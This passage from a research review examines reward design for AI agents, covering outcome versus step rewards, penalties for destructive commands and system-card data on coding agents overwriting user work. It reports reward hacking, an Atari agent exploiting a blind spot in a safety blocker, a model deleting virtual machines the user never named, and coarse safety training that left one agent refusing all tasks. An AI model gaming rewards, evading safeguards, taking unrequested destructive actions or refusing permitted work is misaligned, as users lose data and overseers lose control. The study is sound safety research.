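Unlike the OpenAI study, this one used the reward model in reinforcement learning. One small model, Mistral-7B, started at 28.6% accuracy on MATH. Training with an outcome reward model raised this to 31.3%, while training with rewards at every step raised it to 33.0%. On GSM8K the figures were 77.9%, 81.8% and 84.1%. The gains show that step rewards can help even when every label comes from final answers, because they indicate which part of a solution determined whether it succeeded.

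On 160 steps that the researchers checked by hand, hard labels from a strong model were 86% accurate with four completions per step, but less accurate with more. A hard label counts a step as good if at least one completion recovers from it. If each completion has a 20% chance of recovering from a wrong step, that step will be labeled good 83% of the time with eight completions.

Later methods get step scores from outcomes more efficiently. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a model on final answers to estimate the chance of success after each step, and marks an error where the estimate drops sharply. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the PRIME method derives its step rewards from outcome labels, so it needs no separate step labels, and it keeps updating the reward model on the agent's latest attempts.

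For the database agent, all of these labels have the same weakness as the outcome reward. Suppose the agent has finished its work and decides to delete the temporary data without checking the connection. On average, 99.98% of completions from that point succeed, compared with 100% after a check. In 999 episodes out of 1,000 there is no hazard, so all eight completions succeed whether or not the agent checks, and the labels are identical.

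Even when the connection points to live data, each careless completion has an 80% chance of doing no harm. The hard label becomes 0 only if all eight completions end in disaster, which happens in about one in 390,000 such episodes. The soft label is more sensitive and falls to 0.8 on average in hazardous episodes, but only one episode in a thousand is hazardous. If a quarter of completions fail for unrelated reasons, the standard error of a soft label based on eight completions is about 0.15, more than 700 times the average difference that a check makes.

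The labels can also favor the wrong action. If the agent must hand the task back when it finds live data, and an unfinished task counts as a failure, then only 99.9% of completions succeed after a check, and skipping the check gets the higher average label. A method like the one in *AutoPSV* could label the agent's decision to stop and report the live database as its first error, because the estimated chance of success drops sharply at that step.

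Labels computed from completions only spread the information in the final result over the steps that led to it. This is useful in mathematics, where the result reflects most mistakes. Information about careful habits that the result doesn't reflect has to come from another source, such as a person, a written rule or a model judge.

Researchers can easily overlook this limit when they move from mathematics to agents. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes earlier work on agents that used eventual outcomes to estimate whether an action was correct, because correctness is less clear-cut than in mathematics. This is a sensible way to learn whether an action helps with the task, but the record alone shows whether the agent displayed the path before it deleted a folder. In the paper's own method, a program checks each step using the operation's declared inputs and outputs,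 without step labels. A developer could use the same approach to define a delete operation that accepts only a confirmed target.

Completions could also supply the missing information if the developer changed the situation first. For example, they could copy an episode just before the deletion and point the connection at planted live data in half of the completions. Skipping the check would then lower the success rate by 10 percentage points, which a few dozen completions could detect if little else went wrong. But the developer would still have to decide which hazard to plant, so this method also relies on judgement from outside the original result.

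### Why DeepSeek dropped process reward models

*DeepSeek-R1*, published in January 2025, reports large gains in mathematics from outcome rewards. For mathematics and code, DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero, an early version of its model, for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer inside the proper markers. The reward did not assess the reasoning itself. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also began to verify its work, reconsider earlier steps and try alternatives without being taught to.

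This is good evidence that outcome rewards can teach models to check their work when checking often affects the result. Rereading a calculation can change the answer to a competition problem, but backing up data before deleting it almost never affects the outcome of a task.

DeepSeek had also tried process reward models and abandoned them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the company found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. It also found that a learned process reward leads to reward hacking, in which the model scores well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage, and that the reward model then needs repeated retraining. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the company extends this objection about reward hacking and retraining to all neural reward models for reasoning tasks, including those that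 grade outcomes.

These are serious objections to scoring every step of an argument with a learned model. They apply less to scoring a few habits around destructive commands, because a delete command is a well-defined step and a script can recognise some of the habits. Reward hacking is still a problem for habits that need a model judge, and even a script can reward an agent that follows a habit in form only.

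DeepSeek did reward some conduct. R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so for the later R1 model the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. This slightly reduced performance, but the company kept it because people found the result easier to read. A bonus for checking before deletion would be similar. It would depend on how the agent worked, a program could compute it on every attempt, and the developer might accept a small loss in task performance to get it. For safety, DeepSeek also trained a reward model that assessed whole responses, including the reasoning. It used preference-based rewards of this kind only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

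### Whether outcomes contain enough information

A theoretical result published the following month also favors outcome supervision. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that, under standard conditions, the added difficulty of learning from an episode's total reward instead of a reward for each step is at most polynomial, so it grows no faster than some fixed power of the episode's length. Many theorists had expected a large difference, perhaps one that grows exponentially with length.

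The proof turns one kind of data into the other. Take a collection of recorded episodes, each with its total reward, and search for a function that assigns a reward to every step so that the sums match the totals as closely as possible. Then use this function to fill in step rewards for a second collection of episodes, and run any method that needs them. Let J(π) be the true average reward of a policy π, and Ĵ(π) the estimate from the fitted step rewards. With high probability, and ignoring a constant factor,

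|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ H^(3/2) × √(C × log(K/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps in an episode, n the number of episodes, K the number of candidate reward functions, and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. C measures how well the recorded data covers the situations and actions that matter to the new policy. It is the largest ratio, across all combinations of a situation and an action, of how often the new policy reaches that combination to how often the policy that produced the data did.

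Suppose each episode has 20 steps with two options at each, the recorded agent chose at random, and its choices didn't affect which situations came next. A new policy that always takes the first option follows a sequence that the recorded agent followed about once in a million episodes. But the recorded agent took the first option half the time at each step, so C, the step-by-step ratio, is only 2. Jia and colleagues prove that the step-by-step ratio is enough even when the data contains only total rewards.

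This guarantee can require a very large n when hazards are rare. If the recorded agent checked its target only 1% of the time, C is at least 100 for a policy that always checks. A hazard's rarity does not raise C, because both policies meet it equally often in the same environment, but it does require a very precise estimate. A check is worth 0.0002 in the database example, and to guarantee an error that small, n has to be at least 25 million even if every other factor in the formula equals 1. With C at 100, n has to be 2.5 billion. These values are sufficient for the guarantee, but a smaller n might be enough for a real system. Rescaling the rewards doesn't help. If a disaster wastes 10,000 hours and a check saves two hours on average, rescaling the rewards to run from 0 to 1 makes the check worth 0.0002 again.

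Coverage fails completely if the training environment contains no live data. The guarantee applies to different policies in a single environment, so it doesn't extend to a customer's system with hazards that never appeared in the recorded episodes. Adding step rewards from the training environment would not fix this.

The theorem also assumes that the total reward is the sum of the step rewards that process supervision would reveal. Outcome and process data then measure the same objective at different levels of detail. A bonus for careful habits changes that objective. If the pass-or-fail score doesn't penalize a missing check, the step rewards that add up to it won't either, however much data there is. The theorem is a good reason not to pay for step labels that only break down a satisfactory outcome score, but it doesn't help a developer whose outcome score leaves something out.

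A second theorem in the paper is relevant to step labels computed from completions. An action's advantage is how much better the expected result is after the action than before it. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding each step with its advantage leaves the best policy unchanged. Rewarding each step with the expected result itself, as a soft label from completions does, can make a worse policy optimal. Roughly, this is because adding up chances of success rewards an agent repeatedly for staying in a promising position.

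For a database agent that checks half the time, the advantages are

A(check) = ½ × (hdL − c) = −0.0049

A(skip) = −½ × (hdL − c) = +0.0049

With the penalty for effort included, a perfect step reward derived from the outcome therefore discourages the check. If checking carried no penalty, the two advantages would be +0.0001 and −0.0001. The outcome reward gives almost no incentive to prevent rare disasters, and step rewards that reproduce it more accurately also reproduce this flaw more exactly.

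The theorem applies only to previously recorded episodes. Jia and colleagues leave open how to extend it to agents that gather new data as they learn, as in most reinforcement learning on language models.

### First-error penalties and mixed rewards

By 2026 the practical question had become how to use step scores in training without losing the strengths of outcome rewards. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, compared four rewards on mathematics problems. One was the usual group-relative training on final answers. A second mixed correctness with the average score from a process reward model:

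r = λ × (average step score) + (1 − λ) × (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0)

A third gave wrong answers some credit according to the share of steps before the first error.

The fourth method, which the paper introduces, uses the process reward model only to find the first mistake in a solution whose answer is wrong. The steps before the mistake earn partial credit and the rest earn nothing. In a sample of 3,000 wrong solutions, 88% began with at least one correct step, and on average the first mistake came about a third of the way through. Ordinary outcome training discourages these correct steps along with the wrong ones. The table gives average accuracy over eight sets of test problems for three versions of the Qwen3 model, with sizes in billions of parameters.

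| Reward | 4B base | 8B base | 4B instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 33.7% | 36.6% | 42.9% |
| Final answer mixed with average step score | 31.8% | 35.2% | 39.8% |
| Partial credit for the share of correct steps | 32.4% | 35.0% | 43.1% |
| Credit up to the first error | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.8% |

The simple mixture did worse than final answers alone on all three models, by 1.4 to 3.1 percentage points. This is a concern for anyone who plans to add a conduct score to an outcome reward, because a bonus for careful habits is also a mixture. However, the study's mixture averaged uncertain scores over every step, while a habit bonus can be small and depend on a definite event. Developers should still measure whether the bonus reduces performance on ordinary tasks.

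Crediting only the steps up to the first error did better on average than the other methods, and beat rewarding final answers alone by 1.4 to 1.9 points. It makes the reward model's task easier, since the model has to locate a mistake but doesn't have to give every step a meaningful score. The method also subtracts the group's average without dividing by the spread, which avoids the distortion that magnified the penalty for effort in the database example. Models did learn to split their work into more and smaller steps to collect extra credit, but withholding the reward for the last stretch before the mistake largely removed that incentive.

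Liu and colleagues also prove a result that seems to contradict Jia and colleagues' theorem on outcome supervision, but the two are compatible because they make different assumptions about coverage. In a simplified tree of reasoning steps where correct paths are rare, the number of samples needed to learn from final answers grows at least as fast as 2^H/H, where H is the number of steps. With credit for correct beginnings, it grows only in proportion to H. For 20 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 52,000 samples compared with 20. Jia and colleagues assume recorded data that already includes the important steps, while in the tree a learner has to find them, and final answers don't help it until it happens to reach a correct one.

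The database agent has the opposite problem because it succeeds almost every time and disasters are rare. The first-error method looks for mistakes only in solutions with wrong answers, so a careless deletion that ended well would earn full credit. To use the idea for safety, a developer would also have to look for the first careless step in successful episodes and penalize it. The agent would then lose reward for deleting without a check but keep the credit for its good work before that step.

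### From reasoning errors to rare losses

Trace error is the measure in these studies closest to what a developer of agents needs to know. It counts bad steps among attempts that passed, and the agent equivalent would be the share of successful episodes in which the agent deleted something without checking. DeepMind's graders read 200 correctly answered problems per model. Reading 200 records of successful deletions would likewise be enough to show whether an agent skips the check half the time or a tenth of the time.

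The same 200 records would provide almost no information about disasters, because if the agent never checked, there would be only a 4% chance that at least one of them contained a disaster. The mathematics studies had no severe losses to measure, and they counted a trivial arithmetic slip towards trace error just as much as a badly confused argument. They therefore can't show how many disasters a lower rate of careless steps would prevent, which depends on whether checking works and whether the agent still checks when a hazard appears.

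The accuracy results carry over to agents less well than the findings on trace errors. Lightman and colleagues wrote that process supervision had a "negative alignment tax", because the safer method also solved more problems, but said it was unknown how far this would extend beyond mathematics. A correct step in a proof helps to reach the answer, whereas a backup takes time and usually makes no difference to the task. Rewarding backups may therefore slightly lower an agent's measured performance, as DeepSeek's reward for consistent language did for its model. Testing whether such rewards reduce disasters requires experiments in which agents can do real damage, even if only in a simulation.

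## Experiments that penalise dangerous steps before harm occurs

The mathematics experiments had no severe losses to measure, but researchers have also trained agents that can delete files or lose lives in a simulation. *RLVP* is the most direct test of grading conduct. Li and Shi kept the usual reward for finishing a task and added penalties for breaking rules along the way.

### Penalties on single actions

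Before each action, an ordinary program compares the action with the state of the system. If the action breaks a rule, for example by changing a file the agent has never read, the action's tokens get a penalty of −λ. If the action meets an outstanding requirement, such as reading the file, its tokens get a credit of +β. Training standardises these scores and the outcome reward separately, then combines the two.

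Li and Shi first tested this in simulated system administration and customer service, using Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. With the full method, nearly every episode was free of violations and task success stayed high. They then used TerminalBench, where agents run real shell commands inside a disposable container. The rules flagged destructive commands, such as those that delete a directory tree or drop a database. The table gives averages over five training runs of a model with 4 billion parameters.

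| Measure | Outcome reward only | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Harmful actions per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

Harmful actions fell from about 0.9 to 0.05 per productive action, so the agent did not become safer by doing less. But two harmful actions in every three episodes is still a lot, and the results varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.63). The model was also too weak for the benchmark, so the experiment can't show whether the penalties would make a capable agent less useful. The difference in tasks completed is smaller than the variation between runs.

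### When an extra score helps

Group-relative training learns only from differences between attempts at the same task. If O is the outcome score, Φ the score for conduct and β its weight, the variance of the total reward within a group is

Var(O + βΦ) = Var(O) + β²Var(Φ) + 2βCov(O, Φ)

When all attempts succeed or all fail, O is constant, so only the middle term remains. Li and Shi conclude that an extra score helps when it varies within groups whose attempts all have the same outcome.

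In the database example, if the agent checks half the time, 99% of groups of eight attempts contain both careful and careless ones. If it checks 1% or 99% of the time, 7.7% of groups do, which is still far more than the 0.16% of groups in which a disaster occurs when the agent never checks. The covariance matters if checking also lowers the outcome score. For example, if the outcome score includes a penalty of 0.01 for the effort of checking, a bonus of exactly 0.01 for checking cancels it and leaves no variation to learn from.

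Credit for progress often fails to supply this variation. Li and Shi examined 48 software repair tasks and found that two-thirds had only one failing test, so the share of tests fixed gave no more information than pass or fail. On the rest, a 30-billion-parameter model fixed no tests in any of 156 attempts. Partial successes were more common in theorem proving, and credit for progress helped there. With it, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 90% success after an average of 4.4 rounds of training, compared with 7.0 with outcome rewards alone.

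Conduct scores can vary even when every attempt fails. On another set of repair tasks, an 8-billion-parameter model solved almost nothing. With outcome rewards, it kept taking about 1.5 productive actions per episode. With conduct scores, this rose to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another, partly because the scores rewarded such actions directly. The agent also repeated failed commands less often. These better working habits did not make up for its lack of skill, and it still solved no tasks.

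### The inaction trap

If training only penalises bad steps, an agent can avoid every penalty by doing nothing. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap. They demonstrated it by penalising a 30-billion-parameter model for invalid steps in proofs, without rewarding finished proofs. Success fell to almost zero in all three runs. Adding credit for progress fixed this in only one of three runs, while three reward schemes without penalties kept the model working in every run.

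An outcome reward gives the agent a reason to act only if it outweighs the penalties. Suppose an agent's reward were 1 for success minus a fixed penalty for each harmful action. At the TerminalBench rates for outcome-only training, 12.2% success and 3.71 harmful actions per episode, any penalty above 0.033 would make the average reward negative, so doing nothing would score better. For an agent that succeeded 90% of the time and took one harmful action per episode, the penalty would have to exceed 0.9. The risk that the agent learns to do nothing is therefore greatest early in training and on hard tasks. Li and Shi's separate standardisation changes the exact figures.

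Badly chosen rules can have the same effect. In simulated airline customer service, an agent trained with a general rule to confirm before risky actions soon stopped taking those actions. Agents trained with rules drawn from the airline's policy kept taking them, but on average scored no higher than agents trained with outcome rewards alone. The agents' main difficulty was working out which permitted change the customer wanted, and no simple rule covered that.

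Li and Shi propose four design rules:

- Penalise a definite action that a program can recognise, and never a lack of progress.
- Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act.
- Pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant action. Without the credit, their agents learned more slowly and less reliably.
- Make sure the agent sometimes performs the compliant action already, and that it can't satisfy the grader without really performing it.

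To test whether rewards could teach an action that the agent never tried, the researchers made a protected file that appeared to accept changes but silently discarded them. To change it, the agent first had to read an access-control file and request access. The agent never read that file, even when its instructions stated the rule, so the rewards had nothing to reinforce. Every method that relied on rewards alone failed completely, but after one scripted demonstration was added, the agent succeeded on every new example. A developer whose agent never makes backups would need to show it how to make one before a bonus for backups could work.

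Li and Shi preferred programmed rules to model judges because the grader needs to be hard to fool. They tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model that judged its own conduct. It caught every violation, but about 6% of the actions it flagged had broken no rule. Training on its judgements left 0.94 violations per episode and no completed tasks, compared with 0.38 violations and 33% success for a programmed rule. The 33% is uncertain, because its standard deviation of 47 points is what three runs would give if one completed every task and the other two completed none. The judge was also very small, and a stronger one might do better.

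### Neglected rules and rare disasters

These experiments show that penalties can teach agents rules that outcome rewards leave out, but not that following those rules prevents rare disasters. The agents trained only on outcomes broke rules in nearly every episode, so the researchers were correcting a common fault that was easy to count. If the remaining violations were concentrated around live data, even a sixfold fall in rule-breaking might prevent very few losses.

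### Agents that forget old dangers

Years before language-model agents, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) penalised states close to catastrophe in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. They worked with deep Q-networks, which learn to predict the future reward from each action and usually choose the action with the highest prediction. Once such an agent avoids a danger, examples of that danger disappear from its recent experience, and later training can overwrite what it learned. Larger penalties don't solve this, because the agent forgets those too. In the logistic model used earlier for the database agent, carelessness fades ever more slowly, whereas forgetting can make it return.

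Their remedy was a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability F(s) that a state s will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps. Half of its training examples come from the moments before past catastrophes, which it keeps permanently, and half from safe states. The main network then learns to predict

r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ the next state, Q(s′, a′) the predicted future reward from action a′ in that state, and λ the strength of the fear penalty. The maximum is over the available actions.

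In the simple game Adventure Seeker, a player earns more reward higher up a hill but dies if it goes over the edge. The ordinary agent learned to stay safe, but later began walking right, toward the edge, every time. All the agents with fear models stopped dying within 14 runs. The method also reduced deaths in the video game Asteroids and helped an agent learn Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road. In Seaquest, a submarine game, it raised the score but left the death rate about the same.

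The timing of the penalty also mattered. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a fear model that looked five moves ahead sometimes failed because the pole was already certain to fall by the time the penalty applied. Looking 20 moves ahead worked better. Similarly, a penalty for deleting live data would be more useful if it applied while the agent was still choosing what to delete.

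Lipton and colleagues also prove that, with rewards between 0 and 1 and an accurate fear model, the penalty lowers the average reward by at most λε if the best policy spends at most a share ε of its time in danger states. For a database agent, this favours penalising unchecked deletions rather than all deletions, because good work often requires a deletion but rarely an unchecked one.

The fear model still has to learn from catastrophes, which the database agent would rarely or never encounter in training. A programmed rule about checking can work from the start because someone has already defined which behaviour counts as careless.

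### A blocker trained on human interventions

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to prevent all catastrophes during training. A person watched an agent play an Atari game for about four and a half hours, blocked every catastrophic move and substituted a safe one. The agent received a penalty for each attempt. The researchers then trained a "blocker" network on these interventions, and it took over from the person.

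The definitions of catastrophe were artificial. In Pong, it was a catastrophe if the paddle got too close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders, if the agent shot its own barriers. In both games the blocker prevented every catastrophe and the agent still learned to play well. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

Road Runner was harder because the character could die in many ways. An earlier version of the blocker appeared to work until the agent, after 16 million frames, found a spot at the top of the screen where the blocker failed to detect danger. Dying there let the agent repeat an easy level and collect more points, so the death rate returned almost to its original value. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels and retrained the blocker, which then cut the death rate on the first level from its original 0.005 per frame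 to 0.0001.

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents with penalties but no blocking, for comparison. These agents never stopped causing catastrophes, even though the penalty in Pong was larger than anything they could win. To find out why, the researchers counted how often the Pong agent with blocking still attempted catastrophic moves. It attempted about one every 80 episodes while it continued to learn, and about one every 300 when they froze its network. The probability it assigned to such a move swung between one in a billion and 30%, which suggests that it was forgetting what it had learned.

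Language-model agents may forget less. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 84% of the gains from safety training remained after later training for helpfulness. The tests used a simulator in which one language model imitates the tools and another scores safety and helpfulness. The result is encouraging, but an overall safety score could stay high even if an agent lost a habit it seldom used.

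Human labels become very expensive when catastrophes are rare. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time needed as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per catastrophe × 120 catastrophes, or a little over four hours. If the agent had already learned to avoid the danger and caused only one catastrophe in 100,000 observations, the same job would have taken about 110 days of continuous work.

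Labelling risky habits, such as skipping the check before a database deletion, takes much less time than labelling disasters. Suppose a person needs a minute to read each deletion record and the blocker needs 120 bad examples. If the agent skips half its checks, finding 120 unchecked deletions would take four hours. If one in 5,000 unchecked deletions causes a disaster, finding 120 disasters among them would take 10,000 hours.

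### Why progress differs from care

Process reward models for agents usually score progress towards the goal. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, argue that an agent's actions have no clear-cut correctness, unlike steps in a proof. For example, an agent that clicks the wrong link can press the back button. They therefore train a model to estimate Q(s, a), the chance of eventual success after taking action a in state s, and measure progress as the change from one step to the next:

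Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

This works well for finding good actions. On a simulated shopping site, a 3-billion-parameter agent guided by the model succeeded in 76.0% of tasks in the widest search tested, compared with 54.5% when guided by a model trained only to estimate the chance of success. The other agent tasks were moving through a grid world and crafting items, and none of the tasks measured harm.

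Preparation can count as progress when the task depends on it. Xi and colleagues give the example of an agent that must leave a page to log in before it can post a comment there. Logging in earns credit because it raises the chance of success, which making a backup usually doesn't do. The comparison with a back button also doesn't hold for a deletion that nobody can undo.

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, note that irreversible actions such as deleting a file also make it hard to label steps by replaying an episode many times. They avoid step labels by comparing a trained model π* with its earlier version π₀. Their score for an action a in state s is

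β log(π*(a | s) / π₀(a | s))

where β here is the weight of the training penalty for drifting from the earlier model. The score is high for actions that training made more likely. It helps to pick the best of several attempts and to locate errors, but like other step scores derived from the outcome reward, it would rate the database agent's check slightly below skipping it.

### Harm and usefulness in tool-using agents

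Recent studies of language-model agents mostly grade safety over the whole record of an episode, not at each step. Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in a sandbox to treat benign, sensitive and malicious requests and tool outputs differently. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) also rewards whole records, to teach an agent when to run a safety check and when to refuse.

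*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) used more detailed criteria. Its reward combines scores for tool choice, tool arguments, the safety of the reply and helpfulness. Programs check every criterion except refusal, which a model judges. The table compares this reward with a coarser one based on Sha and colleagues' rules. Risk is the average failure rate on four safety benchmarks, and usefulness is accuracy on a separate test of tool use.

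| Model | Training | Risk | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None added | 52.7% | 83.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Coarse rules | 24.2% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Detailed criteria | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | None added | 54.8% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | Coarse rules | 26.4% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | Detailed criteria | 24.8% | 82.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | None added | 37.1% | 68.4% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Coarse rules | 24.6% | 0.0% |
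| GLM-4.7-Flash | Detailed criteria | 28.2% | 71.0% |

The GLM results show why a study has to measure both harm and usefulness. The agent trained on coarse rules had the lowest risk of the three versions, but it had stopped working properly. Training with detailed criteria avoided this problem, although it reduced risk less than it did on the smaller Qwen model.

Most of this improvement concerns malicious requests and attacks, which made up 2,000 of the 2,353 training tasks and three of the four safety benchmarks. In one example closer to the accidents discussed here, a user asked agents to "clear unnecessary files". Most of the comparison agents deleted files, while the agent trained on detailed criteria asked for confirmation. A single case can't show how often the agent would ask.

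*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) studies more directly whether agents are careful enough to use the least powerful tool that will do the job. Each of its 544 simulated scenarios offers three narrow tools and three broader ones, all capable of completing the task. The narrow tools sometimes return temporary errors, such as a lost connection. An agent fails if it uses a broad tool while it still has a narrow one left to try.

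Agents were much less careful after tool failures. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in only five scenarios, but chose one in another 48 after one or two narrow tools had failed. The PocketOS deletion also followed an ordinary obstacle, a credential mismatch.

The researchers first trained models on examples of good behaviour, then used reinforcement learning. The reward was highest for finishing with a narrow tool, and the penalty was largest for using a broad one without trying a narrow one first. Qwen3-8B's unnecessary use of broad tools fell from 64.9% to 27.02% of scenarios. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, from 81.55% to 81.27%, and its score on a tool selection test rose from 79.37% to 79.50%. These tests suggest that the model kept its general abilities, but they don't measure how many of the scenarios it completed. The study also can't separate the effect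 of the rewards from that of the examples.

Training agents to refuse harmful requests did not reliably teach them to avoid unnecessarily broad tools. When Yang and colleagues tested an existing refusal-training method on Qwen2.5-7B, the model's harmfulness score fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its unnecessary use of broad tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. A developer who wants an agent to limit its access or check its targets probably has to train and test those habits directly.

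These studies of language-model agents counted rule violations, unsafe responses or unnecessary privileges, which were common enough to appear in ordinary tests. None measured the rate of rare severe errors after training. Saunders and colleagues tracked catastrophes at rates as low as one in 10,000 frames, but only in a video game where the same dangers appeared constantly.

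## What AI developers' training and incident records show

Developers publish a system card, a report on testing and safeguards, with most major models. OpenAI's cards include scores for destructive actions by a series of coding models, covering a change in training in February 2026 and the period before a run of accidents in July. Unlike the small-model experiments, the cards show how trained caution holds up in widely used products. But each new model differed from the last in many ways, so the cards are weaker evidence than those experiments of what caused any change.

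### A simulated user who makes conflicting edits

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) warns that simple instructions such as "clean the folder" can lead a coding agent to run commands that destroy data. OpenAI had observed that the models behind Codex, its coding agent, were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the episode. For example, an agent might find that a file no longer matches its own last version, mistake the difference for an error, and restore the file.

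OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex alongside a second model that played the user and made conflicting edits, and rewarded the agent if it did not revert them. A program's tests may pass even if the agent reverts the user's edits, so a reward based only on those tests could fail to penalize it.

The company also built a test of whether models preserve users' changes and avoid destructive actions. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88. If the score is the share of test cases passed, the failure rate fell from 24% to 12%.

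Those failure rates were probably high enough to give the training many useful comparisons. If an agent reverts the user's edits in 24% of attempts, 89% of groups of eight attempts contain both a revert and a success, so group-relative training can compare the two. At a 12% revert rate, 64% of groups contain both. In the database example, where the agent never checks its target before deleting, only 0.16% of groups contain a disaster.

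It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new reward, because OpenAI at the same time added instructions to the Codex command-line tool telling the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user before going on. The card gives no score for a model with only one of the two changes. The models were also already improving. According to OwnYourAI, which reproduces the card's scores, the three models before GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.66, 0.70 and 0.75. The jump to 0.88 was larger than that entire earlier gain.

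OpenAI's description also leaves unclear whether this is an outcome reward or a process reward. A grader could compare the user's files before and after the episode, which would be an outcome reward with a seeded hazard, or search the agent's record for reverts, which would be a process reward. Both would penalise damage that ordinary tests miss, but neither necessarily teaches an agent to check for the user's edits, back up files or ask the user. An agent that never looked for the edits would still earn the reward if it happened to leave them alone. The card also omits the size of the reward, how often the simulated user interfered, and whether effort lowered the score.

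### A harder test of the same habit

A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) added a harder test, in which an agent had to undo its own changes after a long session while leaving the user's work intact. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.4 on this kind of task, again with simulated user work to protect.

| Measure | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test of destructive actions | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
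| Long sessions: user's work preserved | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Long sessions: agent's own changes perfectly undone | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

GPT-5.3-Codex did better than its predecessor on the test that resembled its training and worse on the long sessions. It rarely undid its own changes, and it preserved the user's work less often than GPT-5.2-Codex did. It seems more likely that the model lost track of which changes were its own than that it became reluctant to revert anything, since a reluctant agent should also have left the user's work alone. The card does not give the number of test cases, so the difference between 0.18 and 0.08 could be partly chance.

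GPT-5.4's score of 0.53 was far better, but the model still lost or altered user work in almost half of these deliberately difficult cases. The improvement came after OpenAI trained directly for the longer task. Together, the scores suggest that a habit learned in one kind of episode may not carry over to a closely related one, and that developers can miss this if they test only on the original kind.

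When GPT-5.4 operates a computer for a user, it follows a separate confirmation policy, a set of instructions about which actions need the user's approval. OpenAI sets rules for high-risk actions, and developers who build on the model can add their own. The rules are easy to change without retraining the model. In tests of its confirmation behaviour, GPT-5.4 scored 1.00 for financial transactions, 1.00 for high-stakes messages and 0.94 for general confirmations. OpenAI also monitors unnecessary requests for confirmation.

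### Caution without cautious instructions

OpenAI evaluated and released earlier models with extra instructions that helped them avoid overwriting users' data. For GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, it tried to train this caution into the model itself. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the goal as a model that strongly avoids overwriting data and works more autonomously, without the extra cautious prompting. If the training succeeded, the model would be cautious even in software that doesn't include those instructions.

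The tests placed user changes and other data in the agent's way. One score measures only whether the agent avoided overwriting them, while the other also requires the agent to complete the task correctly. Sol is the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, and Luna is the cheapest.

| Measure | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided overwriting | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
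| Avoided overwriting and completed the task | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

Sol's combined score was about the same as that of its predecessor, GPT-5.5, but Sol failed to avoid overwriting in 17% of runs, up from 12%. Some of that rise may come from dropping the cautious instructions, if GPT-5.5 was tested with them. The higher failure rate barely affected the combined score because Sol completed the task in 53% of the runs where it avoided overwriting, compared with 50% for GPT-5.5. A developer who looked only at the combined score would have missed the rise in overwriting.

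Other tests in the card gave a clearer warning. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, including by taking actions nobody had asked for, although the rates were low. The evidence included a deployment simulation, in which OpenAI replays past traffic with a new model and has an automated grader label the results. Sol more often took actions at severity level 3, which covers behaviour, such as deleting data, that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to.

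*危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* (鹭羽, 2026), a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, retells an incident that OpenAI described in the card. During internal use, someone asked Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Sol could not find them where it had been told to look. Without asking or confirming the target, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead. It stopped the programs running on them and forcibly deleted working copies of code until the user objected. Sol then acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be gone.

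This incident called for several careful habits that a process reward could grade. Sol had encountered something unexpected, and the right response was to stop. It was also about to take an irreversible step on machines the user had not named. A test of whether an agent overwrites edits in a coding task doesn't cover either situation very well.

### The July deletions

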